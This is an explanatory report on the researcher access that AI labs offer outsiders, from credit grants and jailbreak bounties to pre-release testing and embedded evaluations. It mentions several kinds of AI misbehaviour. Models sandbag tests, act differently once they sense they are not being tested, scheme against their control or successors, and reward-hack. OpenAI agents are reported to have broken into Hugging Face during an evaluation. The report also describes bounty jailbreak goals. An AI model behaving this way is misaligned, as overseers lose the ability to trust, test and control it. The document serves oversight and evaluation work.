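# AI labs' researcher access programs and the dispute over whether they are enough

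## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offer outside researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop GPT (the models behind ChatGPT), Claude and Gemini respectively, three of the most widely used families of AI models. Their strongest models are closed, meaning that people can pay to use them but only the company holds the files that make up the model. The company also decides what outside researchers may examine and on what terms. Over the past few years, all three companies have set up arrangements for these researchers, ranging from small grants of free use to a few weeks with an unreleased model. People disagree about whether these arrangements are enough. Some think controlled access is sufficient. Others object that an examination isn't independent if the company picks the examiners and sets their terms, and still others think outsiders can study a model fully only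 if its developer publishes it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, inspect its workings and alter it. Some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When a company keeps the weights, the model is closed, and outsiders use it through an API, an interface that sends their inputs to the model on the company's computers and returns its outputs. API credits are prepaid use of that interface, given free or at a discount. Letting outsiders use or study a model through controlled channels while keeping the weights is called structured access. A researcher access program is an ongoing form of structured access that gives approved researchers credits or special access.

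Access also differs in how much the researcher sees. With black-box access, a researcher sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the researcher see and alter everything, including the weights. These labels don't cover whether the company's safeguards are switched on, which matters a good deal in practice. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and also put filters around them. A tester who sees only outputs can still learn things that no ordinary customer can if the filters are off. Much of the access below is for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws.

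### Credits for studying the models

The most limited offer is free use of models already on sale. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits through its Researcher Access Program to study the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society. The credits last 12 months and work on any of the company's public models. OpenAI revised and reopened the program in February 2025 and was still taking applications in August 2026. It reviews them every March, June, September and December.

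According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must work at a university or other research organization, or belong to a nonprofit that does research. They must also live in a country where OpenAI supports its API. Credits arrive four to six weeks after the quarterly review, so someone who applies just after a review can wait more than four months. Researchers who change universities cannot take their credits with them. OpenAI does not extend or add to grants, but recipients may apply again. The usual limits on how fast an account can send requests apply unless OpenAI agrees to raise them. The usage policy also applies, so researchers who deliberately provoke bad behavior in models may lose their accounts.

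OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* invites proposals on alignment (getting a model to pursue what people intend), misuse, economic effects and five other fields. The list on the company's grants portal also includes interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. The credits do not give researchers access to those computations, so an interpretability project on this grant would have to infer the mechanism from the model's outputs.

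Anthropic has a similar program with a narrower subject. It began giving selected researchers access to Claude in 2022, before the model went on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Its External Researcher Access Program now offers free credits for its standard models to people working on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority. The usual grant is $1,000 and occasionally more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The program excludes nonpublic and experimental models because, Anthropic says, it could not sustain such access in a free program with so many users. Ordinary usage policies apply, as they do in OpenAI's program. The sums have changed little since the institute's *Indicator Supporting External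 Safety Research* (2025), which gave $1,000 for both companies.

Google's counterpart is the Gemini Academic Program, which gives credits and higher rate limits to faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* does not specify the amount of credit. The company reviews applications monthly and may withdraw credits at its discretion. The program lists safety only as one subject for evaluations and benchmarks, along with factuality, reasoning and planning. Its other priorities include robotics, rare diseases and materials science. A separate program covers general computing on Google's cloud service for research in any field. Google has offered up to $5,000 to faculty, postdoctoral and nonprofit researchers and up to $1,000 to PhD students through that program.

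The Future of Life Institute also lists a Google DeepMind AI Safety Research Fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year and may give recipients access to models and research infrastructure. If so, it would be the most generous of these offers. But the entry is based on a third-party grants directory rather than on anything from Google, so relying on it would be unwise.

What a $1,000 grant covers depends heavily on the experiment. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. A hypothetical flagship model might cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. If a test has 500 questions, each 1,000 tokens long and each producing 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, one run would cost $2.50 for reading and $50 for writing. The grant would pay for 19 runs, enough to compare several phrasings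 of the same test.

Now take 100 software tasks in which the model works as an agent, repeatedly rereading the record of its own progress. If each task reads a million tokens and writes 40,000, it costs $6, and one pass over the set costs $600. The grant then covers a single pass, with $400 left over and no second pass to show whether the first result was luck. (Discounts for text the model has already read would help somewhat.)

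The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model under restricted release, wrote working software exploits, with the cheapest runs costing just under $50. At that price, $1,000 in credits would buy about 20 runs, if the credits covered that model. R&D World describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars in API use and computing, more than a single grant would cover, to work on questions from two unpublished papers.

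The companies also fund and train outsiders without giving them deeper access. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that funds participants and gives them mentors from its staff.

### Credits for using the models in science

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced much larger programs that supply AI as a laboratory tool. A chemist, for example, may use a model to plan an experiment without needing to learn anything about the model itself. These programs are therefore different from the research access discussed here, which is for studying the models.

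OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers will give 100,000 academics a year of service roughly equal to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). At list price that is $2,400 a person, more than twice the largest grant under the Researcher Access Program. Each recipient may invite four collaborators, and OpenAI has promised not to train on their data. The first 10,000 places opened in summer 2026, and the rest will follow through 2027. The program is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. Axios noted that it does not meet a central request from people who study AI itself, which is access to model weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that withholding weights helps prevent misuse.

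Anthropic opened 10,000 subscription seats to scientists for one year. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage cost $15 a month. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution must register first and can then add lab members. Researchers who need more can apply to AI for Science, where Anthropic now offers up to $50,000 in credits, fifty times the usual grant for safety research. Before this expansion, the limit was $20,000 over six months. Grant recipients still get the standard models, and under the earlier terms Anthropic told applicants that red-teaming work was not exempt from its usage policy.

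Some scientists get looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of the company's services for biological work to vetted institutions that already have service agreements with it. Anthropic is building an access program with the US government to let life scientists use its Mythos-class models, while its more widely available Fable models block professional biology queries. So the companies can vet outsiders and relax safeguards for them. These programs are for people who want to use the models, under agreements that don't come with a $1,000 credit.

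### Invited red teaming and bug bounties

A second kind of access comes by invitation or application, and the company sets the task. OpenAI launched its Red Teaming Network in 2023 to create a standing pool of experts instead of recruiting afresh before each major release. It sought people from well outside computer science, in fields such as law, psychology, healthcare and linguistics, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Invites Domain Experts to Join New Red Teaming Network*. Membership did not entitle anyone to test a model. OpenAI (2024) told applicants that it would choose members for each project according to fit, pay them for their time and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Projects could involve new models or ones already in use.

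The network's current status is unclear. OpenAI's announcement, which describes the network as a complement to outside audits, was still online in June 2026. OpenAI's longer account of external testing, from November 2025, mentions structured red teaming but does not name the network.

Bug bounties pay researchers for results instead of time. Anthropic's have mostly sought universal jailbreaks, which consistently get past a model's safeguards across many topics. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a novel one that worked against an unreleased safeguard system. In May 2025 the top reward rose to $25,000, and Anthropic (2025) gave invited participants early access to an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That round ended on 18 May, and a successor for Claude Opus 4 began four days later.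 By mid-2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to the Future of Life Institute, and participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks.

The public bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March covers abuse and safety risks across its products but excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs private campaigns. One of these, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that, in a fresh chat, made the model answer all five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. Testers had to pass vetting, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and any findings. OpenAI later moved to rolling applications, with GPT-5.6 as the target. Google runs the most open of these programs.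 Anyone outside sanctioned countries can report AI vulnerabilities in its products for up to $20,000, using an ordinary account.

Bounties are good at finding holes in a safeguard. They are a narrow way to study a model, because the company chooses the question and doesn't pay a researcher who spends a month failing to break the filter, even if the researcher learns something about the filter's strength.

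### Testing before release

A few outside organizations test models before release. Anthropic reserves its nonpublic models for "a very limited number" of these partnerships, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable partners. The testers include METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; SecureBio, which looks for biological risks; and Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also take part.

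OpenAI has published the fullest description of how outside testing works, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which distinguishes three arrangements. In one of them, independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. For GPT-5, these teams examined, among other things, the model's ability to work alone for long periods, to deceive, and to carry out cyberattacks. The teams testing for biological and cyber risks had versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

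In a methodology review, outsiders check a company's experiments instead of running their own. While preparing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI trained versions of it for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations. OpenAI said it didn't ask them to repeat the experiments because few organizations outside the large labs have the equipment. That is a fair reason, but it means the reviewers depend on the experiments the company chose to run.

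In the third arrangement, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and fill in structured surveys. OpenAI gave biologists and other experts a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, trained to answer even harmful requests. The experts devised their own biological scenarios and scored how much the answers would help a novice, compared with an expert like themselves.

Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews any material from the pre-release period that they want to publish. It offers all of them payment or credits, which never depend on their findings, and some decline.

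For GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, OpenAI used Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and both government institutes as outside testers. The UK institute also received prototypes of the safeguards and the design of the system that monitors the model, which made weaknesses easier to find. METR had early access but did not evaluate the model directly, citing limited capacity and a longer-term pilot with OpenAI. The testing took place before the public release, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

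Anthropic has disclosed less, but it names the two government institutes and METR among its outside evaluators. For Claude Opus 4.7, the UK institute tested one unreleased checkpoint for cyber capabilities and another for behavior that might point to misaligned goals, with full view of the chain of thought.

Google DeepMind has let outside groups test its models since at least Gemini 1.5 Pro. In early 2024 it gave them several weeks of black-box access to a February checkpoint of that model, through a chat window and an API, and let them turn the safety filters down or off. The company paid the groups, which designed their own tests and checked in regularly with Google's staff. Some worked full-time and others one to three days a week.

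Two years later, outside testers had much the same depth of access. The firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the filters relevant to their field, for risks involving weapons-related knowledge, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. Google DeepMind says it does not log the testers' inputs and outputs, and that it checks each tester's independence beforehand.

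In its 2026 survey the Future of Life Institute asked companies to place the deepest access they had given on a five-step scale:

1. the ordinary API, with its usual filters
2. an API with the safety filters off
3. a helpful-only or base model, without training to refuse
4. a way to train the model further, without safety checks
5. direct access to read and change the weights or the model's internal activity

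Google DeepMind chose the second step and OpenAI the third. Anthropic has no answer on record. The longest continuous access at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind lasted between two and three weeks. Invited testers therefore get less than a month with a more revealing model than the public one, which researchers with credits can use for a year. These answers date from the first half of 2026, and all three companies have released newer models since.

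A few arrangements fall outside this pattern. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic had given employee-level access to one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Anthropic has also let three institutions study data on how people use Claude. Since autumn 2026, some evaluators have worked inside the labs.

| Program | Who qualifies | What the company grants | What it withholds |
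|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organizations and research nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits for 12 months | Unreleased models, weights, exemption from the usage policy |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on safety and alignment topics Anthropic favors | Credits, usually $1,000 | Nonpublic models, weights, exemption from the usage policy |
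| Google Gemini Academic Program | Faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries | Credits of unstated value, higher rate limits | Weights; any guarantee that the credits will continue |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | 100,000 academics, mainly in science and mathematics | A year of service worth about $200 a month | Weights and training data |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers with scientific projects | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Weights; Fable and Mythos models for most biology and chemistry |
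| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | Experts OpenAI selects | Paid projects, sometimes on new models | Choice of project; freedom to disclose the work |
| Jailbreak bounties (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Vetted or invited testers | Rewards of up to $35,000 and $25,000; at Anthropic, sometimes early access to safeguards | Payment for unsuccessful work; freedom to disclose findings |
| Google AI vulnerability rewards | Almost anyone | Up to $20,000 per report | Any access beyond an ordinary account |
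| Testing before release, OpenAI | Selected firms, nonprofits and government institutes | Early checkpoints, helpful-only models, some chains of thought | Weights, unlimited queries |
| Testing before release, Anthropic | A very small number of partners | Unreleased checkpoints, chains of thought for the UK institute | Full terms undisclosed |
| Testing before release, Google DeepMind | Selected outside firms | Models with relevant filters off, for two to three weeks | Helpful-only models, weights, unlimited queries |

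## The case for controlled access

The main argument for keeping weights closed is that nobody can recall them after publication. A developer can release a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one still have it, and dangerous abilities sometimes come to light only after release. If a user works out how to get a model's help with a biological weapon, the company can patch its filters, suspend the account or withdraw the model that day if the model is closed, but not if the user has downloaded it.

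Safeguards are also much easier to remove from a downloaded model. Anyone with the weights can retrain it, and a fairly small set of examples in which the model complies with harmful requests may be enough to undo its refusals. The filters around a commercial model are separate programs on the company's computers, so people who run a model elsewhere can leave them out. OpenAI considered the risk of people removing safeguards when it trained its harmful versions of gpt-oss.

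The companies also have secrets to protect. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a rival with a copy of the weights would have the model without paying to train it. Source code, training data and internal test results are valuable too, and an outside researcher who saw enough of them could leak something. A leak is unlikely, and companies in other industries reduce such risks by dividing sensitive work among several people and appointing an employee to deal with outsiders. But hosting researchers still takes staff time.

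Another reason for controlled access is the privacy of the people who use the models. Records of what they ask Claude or ChatGPT would be extremely useful to researchers, but those records include medical questions, legal trouble and company documents. Releasing a model's weights wouldn't provide this data, because weights contain no record of how people use the model after its release. Only the company has those records, and it can't responsibly hand out raw copies.

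Supporters of structured access argue that outsiders should be able to study a model without possessing it. A company can give vetted researchers more access than the public, see how that goes, and then expand it. OpenAI has done this to some extent. Starting with GPT-4, it let outside teams test early checkpoints, and it went further with GPT-5. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, goes further still, arguing that evaluators working inside a lab could examine its systems and practices more deeply, and under stronger security than if the company provided the same access externally.

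This is a good case against publishing the strongest models, but a weaker defense of the access researchers have now, because a company that can deepen access gradually can also choose not to. Two programs from 2026 provide the best test so far, since both offered much more than credits and short pre-release testing.

### Studying conversations without reading them

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Each group had a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from the Claude chat service, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's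 programming tool.

None of the researchers saw a conversation. They worked through Anthropic Insights, a tool that the company's own staff use for the same purpose. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers the question for it. If the question is open-ended, the tool groups similar answers and Claude writes a short description of each group. If the question is multiple-choice or numerical, the tool counts the answers. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researcher receives the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

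The results depend heavily on how the researcher words the question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking about each user's attitude toward running. Claude will infer an attitude even for someone who only wanted book recommendations, perhaps that the person prefers sedentary activities. Similarly, asking what went wrong in each conversation will turn up problems in conversations that went fine, unless "nothing" is an allowed answer. The descriptions can also exaggerate harm, partly because the tool's instructions tell Claude to favor groups that clearly describe harmful behavior. Researchers would soon notice such mistakes if they could read a few of the chats, but nobody can here, so wrong categories look the same as right ones.

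Anthropic's staff deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practiced on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had spoiled them.

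The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic staff read every group description before sharing it. They kept most descriptions of misuse but edited or removed those that explained how users had gotten around safeguards, and told the researchers why. These changes affected 1.9% of the categories for Stanford, covering 4.28% of conversations, compared with 3.33% and 3.85% for Oxford, excluding the deleted question, and 1.8% and 2.96% for METR. Anthropic later asked for some corrections to the write-ups, all about how they described the tool.

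These are fairly generous terms. Anthropic also published the data the researchers received, so others can reanalyze it, though they can't check it against the chats. But Anthropic had the final say over what data to share, and it picked groups it already knew and trusted, so the pilot doesn't show how the arrangement would work with a researcher the company had reason to fear.

The Stanford group found that people give Claude more serious work than earlier research had suggested. More than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect other people or are hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Misunderstandings were common but often productive, because they led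 people to clarify what they wanted. Claude classified the conversations itself, so the accuracy of all these percentages depends on how well it judges what is consequential.

In early results from Oxford, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Their mix of absorption, frustration and enjoyment looked much like what another study had found in everyday web browsing. METR studied whether newer models save programmers more time. It compared how long tasks took with different Claude models against Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Newer models appeared to be significantly faster. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with developers' actual times from an earlier study.

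Neither Oxford nor METR had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced these results. The samples excluded Team, Enterprise and API accounts, and METR's sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. A productivity estimate that omits company accounts may not hold for programmers at large firms.

Anthropic tested the privacy of the data it planned to publish by giving a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in credits to try to identify users from it. The team failed, although it did link one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each category to make such links less likely.

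The partnerships began in February 2026, and the results came out in August. In between, each project needed several drafts of its questions, a trial on WildChat, legal and privacy review, the full run and a manual check of the output. The researchers then had about 60 days for analysis. Anthropic says the pilot was slow by an AI lab's standards and took a lot of staff and resources, and it was still working out whether it could expand the program. The pilot supports the claim that outsiders can study private data safely, but only three groups have taken part so far.

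### Why evaluators want to work inside the labs

The second program is embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a lab with access to its internal systems or staff. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company's own staff may use a model long before the public does, and a model with goals its developers didn't intend could do serious damage in that time, for example by running outside the company's control or sabotaging its successor. This gap is real, since the outside tests on GPT-5.5 finished late.

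Testing the model also reveals little about the company that runs it. Much of the danger depends on whether the company monitors every internal use of the model and how staff respond when the monitoring flags something, and an evaluator with only API access can't see either of these.

Models are also getting better at telling when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research warns that a model capable of deception could use it to behave well during tests and differently afterward. Evaluators inside a lab can at least look at records of a model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

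Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo says testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator. But the example is hard to dismiss, because a check shortly before release can't prevent an accident that happens months earlier.

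The attack was also part of the background to two promises that September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic went first and Altman followed on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. The commitment was meant as the first step in pacing AI development, or deliberately controlling its speed.

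GovAI wanted the companies to start immediately and cover at least three subjects: how they monitor AI agents used internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. It recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI published its own priorities on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they consisted of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication.

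It is less clear how far Anthropic has carried out its pledge. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September. In November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report worried people who fear that AI will soon build its successors without human help. This outside work is valuable, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic has given evaluators the same access as an employee.

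### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire. The initial assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, a period that tests of a final checkpoint miss.

Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is the broadest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods for aligning or controlling them or their successors. The team is asking whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access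 to selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behavior they had flagged, and computing power for Apollo's own tests. Apollo may talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Transluce has a narrower job and six weeks to do it, starting in early December. It will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited chains of thought. They can also study selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing,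 and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organizations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, the records of the model's attempts, and the reports from the systems that monitor the model, and it will look for failures that OpenAI missed. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to another exercise to test how well the monitoring works.

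Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to analyze the internals of models and help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their access comes close to the deepest level on the Future of Life Institute's scale. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

These agreements are a big step beyond earlier programs. Outsiders had rarely been able to examine a training run or the records of a company's monitoring, and OpenAI offered both without any law requiring it. But the agreements do not provide the access Altman promised. Transluce says its terms are not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the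 company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because staff can point out what an evaluator has missed.

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak in October, so he is not a neutral observer, but the published terms support him on this point. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

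### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo said it was getting less access than it had expected. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training." Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

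OpenAI disputes this. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were still going on. Nightingale sided with Apollo, saying in a memo that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced in November and was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

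Chen's reference to initial access might reconcile the two accounts, if OpenAI meant to start with a small part of training and add the rest later. But even the first stage OpenAI announced covered several models and included monitoring systems and the behavior they had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering Apollo less than that.

It also wouldn't be enough to answer Apollo's four questions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer can't safely continue building more advanced models unless it can answer all of them confidently. Only the first is about training. Records from part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded the model for undermining its developers, but they couldn't show what the model did when OpenAI's employees used it. As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still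 negotiating.

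## The case that company-run access is not independent

Apollo can protest publicly or withdraw, but it can't make OpenAI widen the assessment. Critics of company-run access see this as the basic problem. The company being tested chooses its testers, often pays them or supplies their equipment, and can deny them access or cut parts of their reports. Even when everyone acts in good faith, a company will tend to favor applicants it trusts, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful.

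### Connections and suspended accounts

Academics made this complaint well before anyone worked inside a lab. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues) called researcher access programs "an inadequate substitute for independent research access." Its 23 authors worked on AI safety, privacy, security and law, and many had tested commercial models themselves. They thought the programs had too little money, reached too narrow a group of people, and left companies free to favor researchers who shared their values.

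The authors and their colleagues had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped researchers get into its programs. Applicants without connections might hear nothing, or be rejected without a reason. The authors thought this might be partly because the companies had a backlog of applications and few people to read them.

Researchers who went ahead without approval risked having their accounts suspended. Most large AI companies' terms of service banned jailbreaking a model or getting it to write hate speech, whatever the purpose. The authors knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney, which suspended people most often. The artist Reid Southen had helped show that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem." Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds,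 so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

The threat of suspension also affected people who kept their accounts. Some waited for someone else to try a type of test first, or chose milder material, such as text instead of images. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish.

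The paper also compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users a justification when enforcing their rules, and it found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. A researcher suspended by Anthropic, Meta or Cohere therefore could not expect a reason or an appeal.

That comparison rests on published documents, but much of the other evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, and they did not know how many applicants each program rejected. They acknowledged that their sample left out anyone the risks had deterred from this kind of research altogether. The evidence therefore shows that these things happened, but not how often. The authors also noted that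 OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

### Two kinds of safe harbor

One proposal is a safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test its systems in good faith under stated rules. Security researchers already had similar protection when looking for ordinary software flaws, such as ways into other people's accounts. The proposal would extend it to research on any model behavior that a company's usage policy forbids.

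In the legal half of the safe harbor, a company would promise not to use two US laws to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Researchers would have to leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise couldn't protect them from criminal prosecution, which is up to the government.

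In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" in their existing safe harbors to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher whose results embarrass the company can't rely on protection that depends on the company's own judgment. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" called for an end to the practice.

The technical half deals with suspensions, and the authors suggested two ways to provide it. In the first, companies would let universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers. Each organization would receive its own API keys, choose who could use them, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The authors recognized that a company could work with only a few partners and leave out its critics. They suggested letting the National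 Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the partners.

Under the second approach, the company still decides which applications to approve, but it must answer them by a deadline, publish its criteria, explain its decisions and allow appeals, preferably to someone independent.

One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. The proposal's answer is that protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can review what the researcher did, but less well for suspensions. A company that sees an account asking about nerve agents has to act before it knows what the person will do with the answers. Prior approval by a university would help with suspensions, and is probably the stronger of the two options.

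After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," although Longpre and colleagues still found it unclear what these covered. Companies have since given people more permission to attack their models, but much of it has come through the invited bounties rather than the credit programs. The original proposal was broader and would protect anyone who followed the rules.

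Even a complete safe harbor would protect researchers only in using the access they already have. It wouldn't give them access to unreleased models or training data.

### Permission to publish

Outside testers with early access can see more, but they may need permission to report it. OpenAI published excerpts from its testing contracts in November 2025. One allows noncommercial publication only if the work reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the contract's terms and whatever a tester produces with a model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. Because this rule applies to each version of a model separately, results from an early checkpoint could remain confidential after the finished model goes on sale. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, but not those covering trade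 secrets.

OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's experiments with harmful versions of gpt-oss shows both the value and the limits of this arrangement. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

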